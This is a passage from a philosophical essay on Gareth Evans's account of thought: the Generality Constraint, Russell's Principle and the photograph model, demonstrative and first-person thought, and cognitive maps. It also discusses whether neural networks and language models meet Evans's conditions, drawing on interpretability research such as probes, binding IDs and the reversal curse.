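4. Such a common feature works as a symbol does, so the thinker has a language of thought.

Davies accepted that if research showed our brains to be networks without causal systematicity, we would turn out not to be thinkers, alarming as that would be. He argued that anyone who ruled this out in advance would have to be a behaviourist, who holds that being a thinker depends only on behaviour.

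Egan objects to the second step, which requires one type of internal state to realise the concept and to take part in every process that involves it. Smolensky's networks have no such state. By his own account, the patterns for coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar have only a family resemblance to each other. Egan sees no reason to deny that such a network's inferences about coffee could be exercises of one mastered concept. In her view, Davies built a piece of classical computer theory into what he presented as common sense.

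Schröder (1998), in *Knowledge of rules, causal systematicity, and the language of thought*, argues that Davies's notion of a syntactic property is too weak to yield a language of thought, and that Davies's case for the causal systematicity of thought begs the question. He also objects that the criterion puts distributed networks in the same class as lookup tables, even though a distributed network may have a great deal in common across the cases it handles, while a lookup table's entries have nothing in common.

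Davies demands more than Evans, who required a single ability but no inner word. Egan's reading requires very little, because she says beliefs must be internal causes of behaviour but sets no condition on what unites the inferences that belong to one concept. If nothing in the system unites them, "mastery of one concept" is only another description of its answers. A reasonable requirement, between Davies's and Egan's, is that the system contain something whose loss would damage the whole family of thoughts about bachelors together. Overlapping patterns could meet this requirement if the overlap were what made the inferences work.

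### Whether the outputs are systematic

Experiments on networks have to test separately whether a network's outputs are systematic, whether it reuses one internal state across many thoughts, and whether that reuse explains the outputs. The lookup table shows that outputs can be systematic without a reused state, and a state may recur without affecting the outputs.

In a well-known early experiment from 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to produce the past tense of English verbs, which for regular verbs means combining a stem with "-ed". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the network learned 460 verbs in about 200 rounds of training and generalised fairly well to other verbs. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince found that it did poorly on some new regular verbs, and took this as a sign that networks have trouble with general rules.

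In 1991, Jeffrey Elman gave networks the harder task of predicting the next word in sentences built from 23 words, with a grammar that allowed unlimited relative clauses. In "Any man that chases dogs that chase cats runs", the network had to match "runs" with "man" despite the plurals between them. Elman counted a prediction as right if the network activated all the words that could grammatically come next, and no others. After intensive training, his networks did this perfectly even for sentences outside the training set. Gary Marcus objected that they could not do the same with sentences that used a new vocabulary. Steven Phillips answered that classical systems do no better.

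Language models are hard to test in the same way because their training text covers virtually every construction, so a correct answer may come from memory. Millière and Buckner describe how researchers avoid this problem with artificial datasets that leave chosen combinations out of the training data. For example, a word might appear only as the subject of a sentence in the training set, then as the object in the test set. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published an early dataset of this kind, SCAN, in 2018, and others followed in 2019 and 2020.

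In these tests, transformers, the dominant type of network in language models, were almost perfectly accurate at putting known words into familiar grammatical structures (lexical generalisation) but failed almost completely at producing structures that were absent from training (structural generalisation). For example, a model might have seen phrases such as "on the mat" attached only to objects, as in "Emma saw the cat on the mat", and then be tested on "The cat on the mat slept". But a 2024 study traced much of this failure to accidental features of the notation the models had to answer in. When the researchers adjusted the training data without changing its meaning, standard transformers improved significantly.

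The lexical results matter more for the Generality Constraint, because thinking that the cat is brown after thinking that the dog is brown puts a different constituent into a familiar structure. Coping with ever deeper nesting is closer to *productivity*, the ability to produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn kept productivity out of their main argument because connectionists did not accept it. Rumelhart and McClelland had pointed out that people themselves can hardly understand "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people do better with more time or with pencil and paper, so the limit lies in memory and attention rather than in what they know. A language model that writes out intermediate steps also has something like pencil and paper, which is a reason not to treat its failures when answering immediately as final.

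In 2023, Lake and Baroni changed the training instead of the network. They trained a transformer on many small, randomly generated artificial languages, so that it had to work out the rules of each new language from a few examples. On new instruction-following tasks, the model matched human accuracy and made the kinds of mistakes people make, including some departures from perfect systematicity.

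Millière and Buckner report two sets of objections, from 2023 and 2025. Critics found that the model failed on trivial variations of structures it had learned, and that arbitrary details, such as which label went with which meaning, affected its answers. It also could not generalize beyond its training, for example to a greater number of repetitions. The critics concluded that it had learned a sophisticated kind of pattern matching. Defenders can reply that people are unsystematic too, but this works only where people fail in the same way, and someone who understands an instruction to do something three times would normally understand one to do it six times.

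Another result from 2025 is more favourable. Researchers trained models only on text in which subjects and verbs were adjacent, and the models still applied the rules of agreement correctly when many words separated the two. A model trained on limited data can therefore sometimes go beyond what it has seen. Varied training also helps, as the 2023 experiment showed, but in that experiment the range of the training still limited how far the models succeeded.

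### Whether a network reuses one internal state

A transformer gives each token a list of numbers called a vector. The word "dog" starts with the same vector in every sentence. In the network's layers, a procedure called attention adds information from the other tokens, so "dog" in "the dog is brown" ends up with a different vector from "dog" in "the dog is asleep". The starting vector is a single state that the model reuses everywhere, but this shows only that the model identifies the same word. The important question for Evans is whether the later vectors, which carry the information from the context, still share something that stands for the dog. Smolensky's coffee example raises the same question.

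Researchers look for such common elements with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to detect some feature from the network's activity. Millière and Buckner give the example of a probe that predicts whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the probe is accurate on new sentences, the network's activity carries that information in a general form.

A 2023 study of binding by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that on certain tasks language models attach abstract vectors, which they called binding IDs, to objects and their properties. Suppose a model reads that the dog is brown and the cat is black. On this account, it adds one ID to its vectors for the dog and for brown, and another to those for the cat and for black. It can then find the dog's colour by looking for the colour with the matching ID. Because the IDs are added, this method does not need a separate unit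 for every pair of numbers, as Smolensky's does when it multiplies the two patterns. The IDs occupy a part of the model's activity set aside for them.

This is better evidence of reuse than any set of correct answers. The model uses the same tagging procedure for different objects and properties, so it does not need a separate state for each combination. But a tag that links the dog to its colour within one passage is not yet an Idea of the dog, because an Idea would also have to connect the dog in this passage with whatever the model can think about it on other occasions.

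### Whether the reuse explains the outputs

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To show that the network does use it, researchers have to change the information and see what happens to the output. In a 2022 experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, erasing information about singular and plural from a model's activity made the model worse at matching verbs with their subjects, which showed that it had been using that information.

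They also suggest a more exacting test for cases where a model makes a mistake. Suppose it gives a singular subject a plural verb. Researchers can check whether the probe classifies the subject as plural. If it does, they can shift the activity towards singular and leave everything else unchanged. If the model then produces the right verb, there is reason to think it made the mistake because it had represented the subject wrongly.

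The same method can test binding precisely. If binding IDs keep each colour with its animal, exchanging the IDs of *brown* and *black* should make the model answer that the dog is black and the cat is brown, while it still treats the dog and cat as animals and brown and black as colours. If the exchange changed answers about colour but not about who was asleep, the IDs would explain only part of the model's performance. For the model to have what Evans describes, a single ability to think of the dog, the exchange would have to affect the whole range of thoughts about the dog.

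Artificial tasks allow the fullest explanations. In one 2025 study, transformers trained on an artificial dataset learned to bind variables to values by using their vector space as a kind of addressable memory. Another 2025 study worked out the procedure a transformer used to succeed at a test of compositional generalisation, and identified which parts passed on information about position and which fetched what the procedure needed. These networks reuse states, and the reuse explains what they do. Millière and Buckner leave open whether the networks therefore implement a classical system with a language of thought, though this hardly matters for Evans's purposes. Extending these findings from small networks with one task to a large language model is a more serious difficulty, since a large model may have several ways of reaching the same answer.

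### The reversal curse

Binding IDs concern information in the model's context. A different problem affects what a model learned during training. In the *reversal curse*, a model trained on "A is B" fails to produce "B is A". For example, a model trained on the sentence "Marta Lind is the author of *The Salt Road*" (both invented) could say who Marta Lind is but not who the author of *The Salt Road* is.

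This seems to count against the claim that the model has an Idea of Marta Lind. Having an Idea of a person is supposed to enable someone to think indefinitely many thoughts about them, and a person who learns that Hesperus is Phosphorus has also learned that Phosphorus is Hesperus. The model seems instead to have learned to follow one string of words with another. "Marta Lind" and "the author of *The Salt Road*" present her in two different ways, and nobody can be expected to connect them without being told, but the training sentence gave the model exactly the information that connects them.

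A less damaging explanation is that the model has the concepts but fails to recall the fact. People learning a foreign language can often translate a word into their own language but fail to recall it when translating the other way, and we don't conclude that they lack the concept. The Generality Constraint is about which thoughts a thinker can entertain, so a failure to recall a fact does not by itself violate it. To find out which explanation is right, we could put the sentence about Marta Lind in the prompt and ask the same question. If the model then answers correctly, it can combine the constituents in either direction, and the fault lies in how it stored or retrieved what it learned. If it still fails, it probably can't combine them in both directions.

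Even a pure failure of recall would be relevant to Evans, because it would show that what the model learned about an object was available only when the words came in a certain order. Adding every sentence in reverse to the training data might remove the failure, but it would not settle whether the model can recombine what it learned, because the model might have memorised two word orders instead of one. A better test would teach the model one new fact about Marta Lind and check whether the fact affects its answers when she comes up by name, by description and while solving some other problem.

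### The evidence for each grade of the constraint

Whether neural networks meet the constraint depends on which version of it is applied. Networks have long had separate internal responses to different kinds of things, so they meet the lowest grade. There is also good evidence that some networks can recombine at least some constituents. Tests of lexical generalisation show this in the networks' outputs, and the work on binding shows a mechanism that could produce it. If meeting Carruthers's weak version is enough for having concepts, then limits on recombination are no reason to deny that language models have them.

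Neural networks can probably recombine concepts widely when prompted, but this conclusion is less secure. Transformers are nearly perfect on tasks that put known words into familiar structures, and these results are the evidence closest to Evans's table of thoughts. However, the artificial tasks use small vocabularies, and Millière and Buckner note that success on tests often collapses after superficial changes of wording. If such a change leaves a model unable to produce one thought about the dog but still able to produce the rest, this suggests that the model has several narrower abilities rather than the single one Evans wanted.

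Each of these experiments gives the model a sentence or an instruction and records the response. None of them therefore tests recombination without a prompt, the grade that Camp considers most important.

The official version of the constraint allows no gaps except category mistakes, and on present evidence networks do not meet it. Lake and Baroni's model could not extend a familiar instruction to more repetitions than it had seen in training, and one more repetition is not a category mistake. Evans accepted that people may not meet this version either. As for Camp's version, language models can readily write that Caesar is a prime number and add sensible-looking conclusions. To decide whether they think that thought, we would have to know whether the same states are at work when they write about Caesar the number as when they write about Caesar the general.

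## Knowing which object one is thinking about

A thinker who satisfies the Generality Constraint can think of a dog as brown, as asleep, or as anything else they have a concept of. The constraint doesn't explain what makes these thoughts about one particular dog when there are others just like it. Evans's answer starts from Russell's Principle, the claim that nobody can make a judgement about an object without knowing which object it is about.

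Bertrand Russell accepted this requirement but believed that we are acquainted only with the data of our own senses. As Sainsbury explains, he therefore held that someone who says that Bismarck was an astute diplomat is really thinking something like "the first chancellor of the German Empire was an astute diplomat". Evans kept the requirement but held that people can meet it for ordinary things such as dogs. He took "knowing which" to mean being able to distinguish the object from all other things, an ability he called discriminating knowledge. According to Grush, Evans thought a person could have this knowledge in any of three ways: by perceiving the object now, by being able to recognise it, or by knowing facts that are true of it alone.

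### The photograph model

A photograph of an identical twin is of whichever twin stood in front of the camera, even if nothing in the picture shows which one it was. Evans used the name *photograph model* for the view that thoughts get their objects in the same way. On this view, a mental state is about a particular object if its information came from that object by the right sort of causal route, even if the thinker can't distinguish that object from others.

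Evans agreed that many thoughts, including those based on perception and memory, require a causal link to their object, and that a picture or a memory can be *of* a thing because of its causes alone. But he described the content of the picture or memory without mentioning the thing. On his account, a photograph of a red ball on a yellow square has the content that *x* is a red ball, *y* is a yellow square and *x* is on *y*, which fits any scene with a red ball on a yellow square.

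The philosopher Tyler Burge found this inconsistent, because Evans also said that the state is of the objects we compare it with when we judge its accuracy. Grush answers that Evans meant the accuracy of the mechanism that produced the state. Suppose a witness to a crime leaves out the names and writes "X handed the loot to Y". Her report is true of many handovers, but we must compare it with the one she saw to find out whether she is a good witness. So Evans could consistently hold that a memory is of a particular ball and still ask whether having the memory is enough for thinking about that ball.

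Evans believed that the photograph model came from mixing up two discoveries, one about words and one that seems to concern thought. The American philosopher Saul Kripke had argued that a speaker can refer to someone by name through a chain of earlier uses, while knowing almost nothing about the person. In an example from Keith Donnellan, a party guest notices a woman whose martini glass contains only water, and refers to her as "the man drinking a martini". The description is wrong, but the speaker is clearly thinking about the woman. Evans pointed out that the speaker can also see where she is, and that knowing where something is distinguishes it from everything else. The case therefore doesn't show that causal contact alone is enough. Testing the photograph model requires a case in which the causal link is present and the discriminating knowledge is missing.

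### The two steel balls

Openshaw (2018), in *Singular Representation*, gives two versions of Evans's example, both about a man called Sam and two steel balls that look exactly alike. In the simpler version, Sam sees both balls at once at an exhibition, hanging from the same point and rotating about it. Later, anything he believes about either ball he also believes about the other. If he then tries to wonder whether *that ball* is now in Warsaw, there seems to be no fact about which of them he means. The photograph model is compatible with this, since his memory comes from both.

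In the harder version, Sam sees one ball on Monday. A blow to the head then destroys all memory of the visit, and on Tuesday he returns and sees the other ball in the same place. Some time later he thinks back to "that steel ball". For the example to work, he must also have forgotten which day he saw it, since otherwise he could single it out as "the ball I saw on Tuesday". His memory comes entirely from Tuesday's ball, and Evans admitted that we are inclined to say he is thinking about that one, as the photograph model implies. Evans held that we should resist this inclination, because Sam cannot distinguish Tuesday's ball from Monday's.

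His reason was that nothing Sam is aware of or could do connects his thought with one ball more than the other. If someone showed him Monday's ball and asked whether it was the one he had in mind, he would say yes as readily as if they had shown him Tuesday's. Only the causal history links his thought to Tuesday's ball in particular, and Evans found it unclear how a difference in history that need not affect Sam's awareness could change what he is thinking. Michael Devitt had suggested that identifying an object depends on what a person did, such as looking at it. Evans replied that knowing which object is in question is a capacity, and that whether someone has a capacity at a given time depends on what they can do then.

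He also tried to explain why we are tempted to disagree. In one of his examples, a visitor comes to an office with a complaint, and the receptionist tells him that Mr X is the man he wants. The visitor may never have heard of Mr X, but we say that he wants to see Mr X because we know what he is trying to achieve and who could help. Similarly, we say that Sam means Tuesday's ball because we know that he is trying to think about whichever ball his memory came from, and that it came from Tuesday's.

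Burge objects that this explanation gives language too large a role, since psychologists attribute perceptual beliefs to infants and animals that cannot speak. Grush replies that the explanation is about the people who describe the thinker, and works just as well for animals. Suppose scouts from a bee colony find a hollow log for a new hive, and experimenters replace it with a similar log before the colony moves in. We would naturally say that the bees wanted to move to the original log, whether or not a bee can think about one log in particular.

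Evans's explanation shows that we might have the intuition even if Sam had no thought about Tuesday's ball, but it does not show that he has no such thought. Sainsbury thinks the example supports the photograph model, and points out that Evans assumes in passing that Sam would not think of the ball as "the one from which his current memory derives". If Sam did think of it that way, he would know a fact true of Tuesday's ball alone, and so would satisfy Russell's Principle. Sam's memory derives from that ball whether or not he thinks of it that way, and Sainsbury sees no justification for requiring the thinker to appreciate this fact.

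The assumption makes the principle less demanding for adults than it first appears, because almost any adult could reflect in the required way. An animal or a machine with no concept of its own memories and where they come from may still be unable to do so.

### Fundamental Ideas

Evans needed to explain how a thinker could distinguish an object from *all* other things, since nobody can compare it with each of them. He held that every object has a *fundamental ground of difference*, which is what in fact makes it different from everything else of its kind. For the number three, it is being third in the series of numbers. For a position in chess, according to Grush, it is the arrangement of the pieces on the board. A material thing differs from others of its kind by its place at a given time. Its kind has to be included because a statue and the clay it is made of are in the same place at the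 same time.

To have a *fundamental Idea* of an object is to think of it as the thing with that ground of difference. For example, someone has a fundamental Idea of a statue if they think of it as the statue in the middle of the square at noon today. Thinking of three as Frege's favourite number is not enough for a fundamental Idea of three, even if the description is true.

Most of our thoughts about things are not like this. A man may remember his grandmother's clock without knowing where it is now. Evans counts a non-fundamental Idea as *adequate* if the thinker knows what it would be for an identity between it and a fundamental Idea to be true. In the man's case, one such identity is "that clock is the clock now standing in the window of the shop on the corner". He need not believe this or be able to check it, but he must know what would make it true, which is presumably that the clock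 from his grandmother's hall had ended up in the shop. According to Evans, Sam lacks this knowledge. Nothing he can do gives "that ball is the ball now in the storeroom" a meaning that favours Tuesday's ball over Monday's.

Peacocke's explanation of the Generality Constraint assumed that someone with an Idea of a dog knows what it is for a thing to be that dog. Evans explains what this knowledge consists of and how Ideas connect with concepts of properties. Let *d* stand for any fundamental Idea of a material thing, such as *the dog on the doorstep at noon*, and let *a* be a woman's adequate Idea of a dog she remembers.

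1. To have the concept *asleep*, she must know what it would be for "*d* is asleep" to be true, whichever fundamental Idea *d* is.
2. To have the adequate Idea *a*, she must know what it would be for "*d* is *a*" to be true, whichever fundamental Idea *d* is.
3. The thought that *a* is asleep is true if, for some *d*, *d* is *a* and *d* is asleep.
4. She therefore knows what it would be for *a* to be asleep, and can think it.

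The same steps work for *brown*, *limping*, and any other concept she has of a property of material things. She does not have to learn separately how each concept applies to each object. Evans thought a causal link to the dog was insufficient even for perceptual thoughts, because it would not by itself give her this ability.

The argument depends heavily on the phrase "what it would be for it to be true". Evans admitted that he could give no general account of this phrase. He could not explain it in terms of being able to find out whether the thought is true, because he rejected the view that understanding a thought means being able to verify it.

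### Whether the principle demands too much

Burge holds that the work of Kripke and Donnellan refuted requirements like Russell's Principle. He says a person can think about somebody "through a proper name" while knowing nothing that distinguishes them from other people. Grush replies that Burge moves from a claim about words to a claim about thoughts without an argument, although keeping the two apart was one of Evans's main concerns. Kripke showed how a speaker's word can refer to a person, and Evans could accept this. If thinking about a person through a name means thinking of them as the person who has that name, then the thinker knows a distinguishing fact, and the principle is satisfied.

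Grush's reply shows that Burge's example does not refute the principle, but not that the principle is true. Someone who finds the verdict on Sam implausible can raise the same objection without mentioning names.

Sainsbury argues that the notion of an adequate Idea is unstable. The requirement seems hard to meet, since a reader can surely think about a book's author without being able to say where the author was at any time. Evans can answer that the reader only has to know what it would *be* for the author to be the person at some place and time, but this may make the requirement too easy to meet. Kripke described a speaker who knows of Richard Feynman only that he is a famous physicist. Sainsbury points out that this speaker could add that if Feynman were the person standing in front of him, he would ask to attend his lectures. The speaker apparently knows what it would be for that identity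 to be true, so by this standard he has an adequate Idea of Feynman, although Evans denied that such a speaker could think about him. By the same reasoning, Sam would have an adequate Idea of that ball, since he too can say what he would do if it were the one in front of him.

Evans would have to say that Sam and Kripke's speaker only seem to know what would make these identities true, and Sainsbury cannot find a plausible argument for that claim. Sainsbury also suspects that the account is circular. To know what would make "this is the statue in my garden" true, a person must already understand the Idea they express with "this", so the knowledge cannot be what first made that Idea adequate. A defender could reply that having the Idea and having the knowledge are one achievement described in two ways. That would remove the circle, but the knowledge would no longer explain how the thinker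 came to have the Idea.

Openshaw raises a difficulty about objects that have changed. Evans wanted to allow that people can still think about an object they remember after it has changed beyond recognition, so he suggested that a person can do this if they *would* have recognised it before the change. But this appeals to what the person could have done in the past, whereas in Sam's case Evans had insisted on what Sam can do now. Openshaw imagines a woman with two indistinguishable copies of *The Varieties of Reference*, one at home and one at her office. Fires then damage both beyond recognition. She may remember the office copy vividly, but she could not now pick it out by its looks. Evans could answer that she can still think of it as the copy that was in her office before the fire. This seems right, but it makes her thought depend on a description, when it seemed to rest on memory alone.

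### Whether thought needs a fundamental level

John Campbell objects to the role that Evans gives to location. In one of his examples, a woman looks towards a mirror that she has not noticed, set at an angle to her line of sight. She sees the reflection of one tomato, which appears to be behind the mirror, at a spot where another tomato just like it happens to be. Campbell thinks that when she says "that tomato", she refers to the one whose reflection she sees. Evans seems unable to agree, because she takes the tomato to be where the other one is.

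Grush answers that Evans required the ability to locate the object, which people can have even when they are wrong at first about where it is. Evans discussed someone wearing prisms that shift everything they see to one side, who can still find an object by moving around and watching it. The woman could discover the mirror in much the same way. Grush admits that Evans can also be read more strictly, so that she fails to refer until she notices the mirror, and he considers the example borderline. Openshaw, who uses a similar example of a waiter reflected in a restaurant wall, thinks Evans is committed to the stricter verdict and finds it deeply unappealing. The more generous reading is more plausible, and it still excludes Sam, who could walk around the storeroom indefinitely without discovering which ball he remembered.

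Campbell's other objection is that the fundamental level is unnecessary. We learn what "flashing" means by looking at a light and judging that *that light is flashing*. So, he argues, perceptual thoughts come first, and there is no deeper level at which our concepts of physical properties get their meaning. Grush replies that Campbell has confused learning a concept with fully understanding it. A teacher might introduce the idea of mass by giving a child something heavy to lift. A child who would apply the word only to things she could see would not yet understand it, because electrons and black holes have mass too. Evans himself wrote that we begin with training on particular cases and build a more general grasp partly from what that training gives us.

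Grush's distinction shows that full understanding has to go beyond the examples we learned from. It is less clear whether that understanding must be knowledge of how a property applies to things identified by kind, place and time. Evans considered giving up the fundamental level as "needlessly elaborate", and suggested that an objective or impersonal conception of the world could replace it. Adrian Cussins's *Subjectivity, Objectivity and Frames of Reference in Evans's Theory of Thought* proposes a different replacement. According to Grush, Cussins thinks that objectivity comes from being able to coordinate several frames of reference and revise how they fit together, even if each is partly subjective. A traveller who can relate the view from a hilltop to a map and to a friend's directions would then not need a single, wholly impersonal picture underlying all three.

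### Whether Evans argued for the principle

Evans's account of understanding suggests an argument for Russell's Principle, though critics have repeatedly accused him of presenting none. To think that a certain ball is scratched, a person must know what it would be for that to be true. This depends on which ball it is, so the person must know which ball it is. The argument will not persuade someone who thinks that Sam already knows what would make his thought true, namely that Tuesday's ball was scratched. Evans replied that, on such a view, a thinker who has this knowledge and one who lacks it may not differ in what they can *do*.

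Gersel (2017), in *Discriminatory Capacities, Russell's Principle, and the Importance of Losing Sight of Objects*, argues that Evans introduced the principle to ensure that a thinker's abilities are complex enough for *objective* thought, which means thought about a world that exists whether or not anyone perceives it. On this reading, the critics are wrong to assume that its purpose was to explain what fixes the reference of a thought. Gersel connects objective thought with inference because he holds that a thought's logical type depends on which inferences it can take part in. For example, someone who thinks of a ball as continuing to exist out of sight should be able to conclude that if this is the ball they saw yesterday, and yesterday's ball was scratched before they saw it, then this one has been scratched.

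Gersel concedes that singular thought may be possible without satisfying Russell's Principle, but he thinks such thought cannot form part of an objective view of the world. This gives the principle a clearer purpose but makes it weaker than Evans's version. Sam might be thinking about Tuesday's ball after all, but without the connections needed to think of it as one independent object among others.

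### Two identical customer records

A shop's computer system has records for two customers called Maria Santos. They were born on the same day, live in the same building and have each bought one blue lamp, so the records agree in every stored detail. The system produces the sentence "Maria Santos would like the matching shade". If the system has only these details, it is like Sam after seeing both balls at once, and nothing it can do favours one woman over the other.

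If the records are numbered 4071 and 4072, the system can keep them apart without error and add a new entry to one without changing the other. A record's number distinguishes it from all other records in the database, much as being third distinguishes the number three. So there is a case for saying that the system knows which *record* is in question. But the women are human beings, who differ from each other by being in different places, not by having numbers. If both came to the counter, the stored details would fit each of them equally well, and the number would not help tell them apart.

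The difference between the record and the person is clearer if a clerk makes a mistake. Suppose he enters several of the second woman's purchases under 4071, so that half of the record comes from each woman. The record's number is still unique, but it is no longer clear whose record it is.

By Evans's standard, the system can think about one of the women only if it knows what would make "customer 4071 is the woman now at the counter" true. Producing sentences about what it would do if that were true is not enough, unless we accept the easy standard that Sainsbury describes. If the shop gave each woman a card with her record number, the system could match customers to records, but only while the women kept their own cards. Suppose they accidentally swapped cards on Friday. If the system treats customer 4071 as whoever presents card 4071, it has no mistake to correct. If it treats the card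 as evidence of who the customer is, then on learning of the swap it would move the purchases made since Friday to the other woman's record and leave the earlier ones alone. To do this for good reason, it would need to represent each woman as someone who continues to exist between visits, with or without her card.

Several abilities could help to supply this. The system might recognise the women's faces, unless they are identical twins, or keep track of where each of them is. It might instead know another fact that identifies only one person by place and time, such as that the customer of record 4071 opened her account at the station branch at ten o'clock on 3 March. Storing that sentence would only add another detail to the record. The system would have to be able to use it, for instance by asking each woman where she was that morning and revising its records to fit the answers. It could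 also think of the customer as the person whose dealings with the shop produced this record, a thought that Evans assumed Sam would not have. That would require some conception of records and of how people give rise to them.

If a causal link is enough, none of this is necessary. One of the women opened the account that led to record 4071, so the record is about her, just as a photograph is of the twin who stood in front of the camera. The record number is also unnecessary, because two unnumbered records with identical contents would still have different histories. But a defender of this view has to say which cause counts once the clerk has mixed up the purchases, because the woman who opened the account, the woman who made most of the purchases and the clerk who typed them in all helped to produce the record.

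A paper card in a filing cabinet would be about the customer in the same way, but we don't suppose that the cabinet thinks about her. Anyone who accepts the photograph model therefore needs a further condition to distinguish thinking about a person from storing information that came from her. Candidates include free recombination and the ability to draw inferences. On Gersel's weaker version of Russell's Principle, the system might have singular thoughts about the customer once it met such a condition, but those thoughts would not belong to an objective view of the world until it could also distinguish her from everyone else.

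## Thinking about perceived objects, places and oneself

A clerk who looks up from his screen at the woman at the counter can think about her without a record number or a description, because he can see her. Evans thought that seeing a thing, being able to recognise it, and being that thing each give a person a way to think about it without relying on a description. He also thought that all three ways depend on grasping where things are.

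### The informational system

People gather information by perceiving, keep it by remembering, and pass it on by telling each other things. Evans called these capacities the informational system and considered it more basic than belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two equal lines looks longer because of the arrowheads at its ends, even to someone who has measured both and knows they are equal. This person is in an informational state with the content that one line is longer, but does not believe it. A creature could therefore have informational states without having beliefs.

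Evans used the term *information link* for a causal path that brings a thinker information from an object. Grush explains that the path can run through perception, memory or testimony. The information may be wrong, as it was about the woman with the martini glass. In perception, according to Cussins, the link lets the thinker make judgements about the object without inference and disposes them to change those judgements as the object changes. Evans thought a link was necessary for such thoughts but not sufficient, because of Russell's Principle.

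### Thinking of *that* dog

A *demonstrative thought* is one that a person might express with "that dog" while perceiving the dog. It requires a continuing information link with the dog and the ability to locate it in egocentric space. Egocentric space is centred on the thinker and described in terms such as "left", "ahead" and "within reach".

The thinker does not need to know the location yet. In Evans's example, someone hears a beetle eating inside a beam and can home in on it. Evans compares this person to an angler who feels a tug on the line. The angler does not need to think of the fish as "the one at the end of my line", because he can pull it in.

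By contrast, someone watching a footballer on television receives plenty of information about him but cannot use it to find him. Evans concluded that the viewer can think about the player only through a description, such as "the person who is causing these images".

Peacocke thought this was too strict. He imagined a visitor to a fairground who sees an apple through an array of mirrors, some moving. She can see that the apple is red and round but cannot point to it or walk towards it. Peacocke held that she can still think of it as *that apple*, as long as some conceivable further evidence or device would let her locate it. The philosopher John McDowell replied that this condition excludes nothing, since any information link would meet it.

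Cussins proposes a test that falls between these positions. We should ask whether the visitor's surroundings guide her well enough to move towards the apple, correct her missteps and find it again. She probably could not do this if the mirrors were moving. The test explains why the beetle and the footballer differ, without requiring the visitor to know already where the apple is.

A program that describes photographs that strangers send it is in the television viewer's position. It may correctly report that a dog is to the left of a gate, but this gives the dog's place in the picture and does not help the program find the dog. A robot that sees the dog through its own camera and can follow it across a yard has the practical ability Evans required, whatever else it may lack.

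### Recognising a thing again

The clerk may also know a regular customer by sight and wonder, when she is absent, whether she is well. This recognition-based thought depends on his ability to recognize her when he sees her again. Evans considered this ability more basic than the ability to describe someone. Few people could describe a face well enough to distinguish it from every similar one.

The ability cannot require that no look-alike exists anywhere, because then nobody could recognise anyone. But if the customer's identical twin also comes to the shop, the clerk is in the same position as Sam with the two steel balls. Face-recognition software that gives both twins one label is in that position too.

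Even if the woman has no twin, software that represents nothing about people between sightings cannot have an adequate Idea of her, because the thought that she is somewhere now would play no role in its processing.

### "Here" and "I"

Evans modelled his account of first-person thought on thoughts about places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evans on First-Person Thought* explains the comparison with an example. A man who sees a weasel is disposed to think that there is a weasel here, without first identifying a place where there is a weasel and then working out that he is in it. The thought also affects what he does. Believing that there is a weasel in the Wild Wood disposes him to take care only if he also believes that the Wild Wood is here.

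Thoughts about oneself have similar links to information and action. A woman with a headache is disposed to think that she has a headache without having to identify the person whose head hurts. If she believes that she is about to be attacked, she will protect herself. If she believes that Smith is about to be attacked, she will protect herself only if she also believes that she is Smith.

Evans called a judgement that *a* is *F* *identification-free* if the thinker's knowledge of it does not rest on knowing that some *b* is *F* and that *a* is *b*. Suppose the woman sees a torn coat in a shop mirror and concludes that her coat is torn. She may be wrong because the reflection is someone else's. Her judgement about her headache cannot go wrong in this way, so philosophers call it *immune to error through misidentification*. The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker had restricted this immunity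 to judgements about mental states. Evans extended it to judgements about the body. On his view, a person who feels that her legs are crossed does not have to establish whose legs they are.

Evans thought this extension counted against Descartes' view that the self is non-physical. If the ways we know our own bodies are part of thinking of oneself as "I", then we already think of ourselves as physical things. Newstead (2006) objects that Evans cannot simply build these ways of knowing into the first-person concept without begging the question. Brinck (1998), in *Self-Identification and Self-Reference*, objects more generally that information links alone neither fix what a thought is about nor guarantee immunity from misidentification. Evans can partly agree, because he also required a person to conceive of herself as one object among many in an objective world.

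This requirement explains how someone can think of herself in ways that her present sensations do not support, for instance as a person who was once a baby. Elizabeth Anscombe argued that "I" does not refer to anything, partly by imagining a person in a sensory deprivation tank who feels nothing yet can still think "I". Evans answered that such a person is still *disposed* to let information from her body control her thoughts about herself, even though none is arriving.

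But he allowed that "I"-thoughts can fail to refer. If a person's introspective information came from one human being and her bodily sensations from another, her "I"-thoughts would have no single source, and she would be mistaken when it seemed to her that she was thinking about herself.

### Why the thinker needs a map

When a thinker turns round, a dog that was to her left no longer is, even if it has not moved. To think of the dog as a thing with its own place in the world, she needs a way of representing places that does not depend on which way she faces. Evans found this in what psychologists call a *cognitive map*, a representation of how several things are arranged in space. A cognitive map identifies a place by its relations to many landmarks, so it remains useful if a few of them move or disappear. It represents every place in the same way, with none permanently marked as "here".

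The thinker must be able to match what she perceives with what the map represents. Evans wrote that "nothing can be a cognitive map unless it can be used as a map." If she sees a dog ahead of her and can work out where she is standing, she can locate the dog on the map, so she knows *which* dog it is, as Russell's Principle requires. She can think of a remembered customer as someone who must be at one of the mapped places, and of herself as someone who is at one of them now and could be at another. Perceiving, recognising and thinking "I" therefore all depend on being able to relate a viewpoint to a map.

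Evans saw a difficulty in this but died before resolving it. Suppose a woman's map of her town is organised around the station and the church, and an exact copy of the town exists on a distant planet. Her map fits both towns. It is presumably a map of her own town because she has visited the station and church there. But then the map depends on her own history, so it is less impersonal than Evans wanted.

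### Cussins on frames of reference

Cussins considers this problem devastating for Evans's account and traces it to the idea of a special, wholly objective level of thought. He distinguishes two ways of using a frame of reference, such as a street grid or a chessboard. Thought is *frame-relative* if it uses the frame to locate a thing. It is *frame-dependent* if, in addition, the thing can be identified only through the frame, while the frame can be identified without the thing. Thoughts about Piggy, the schoolboy in *Lord of the Flies*, are frame-dependent. A reader can say what Piggy would do in many situations, but it makes no sense to ask whether a boy in the street is Piggy.

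Cussins then imagines an angel that never acts in the world and sees all of it within one fixed frame. All its thoughts would be frame-dependent, so nothing in them could distinguish a real world from a fictional one. He concludes that a perfectly impersonal point of view would lack part of what we mean by objectivity.

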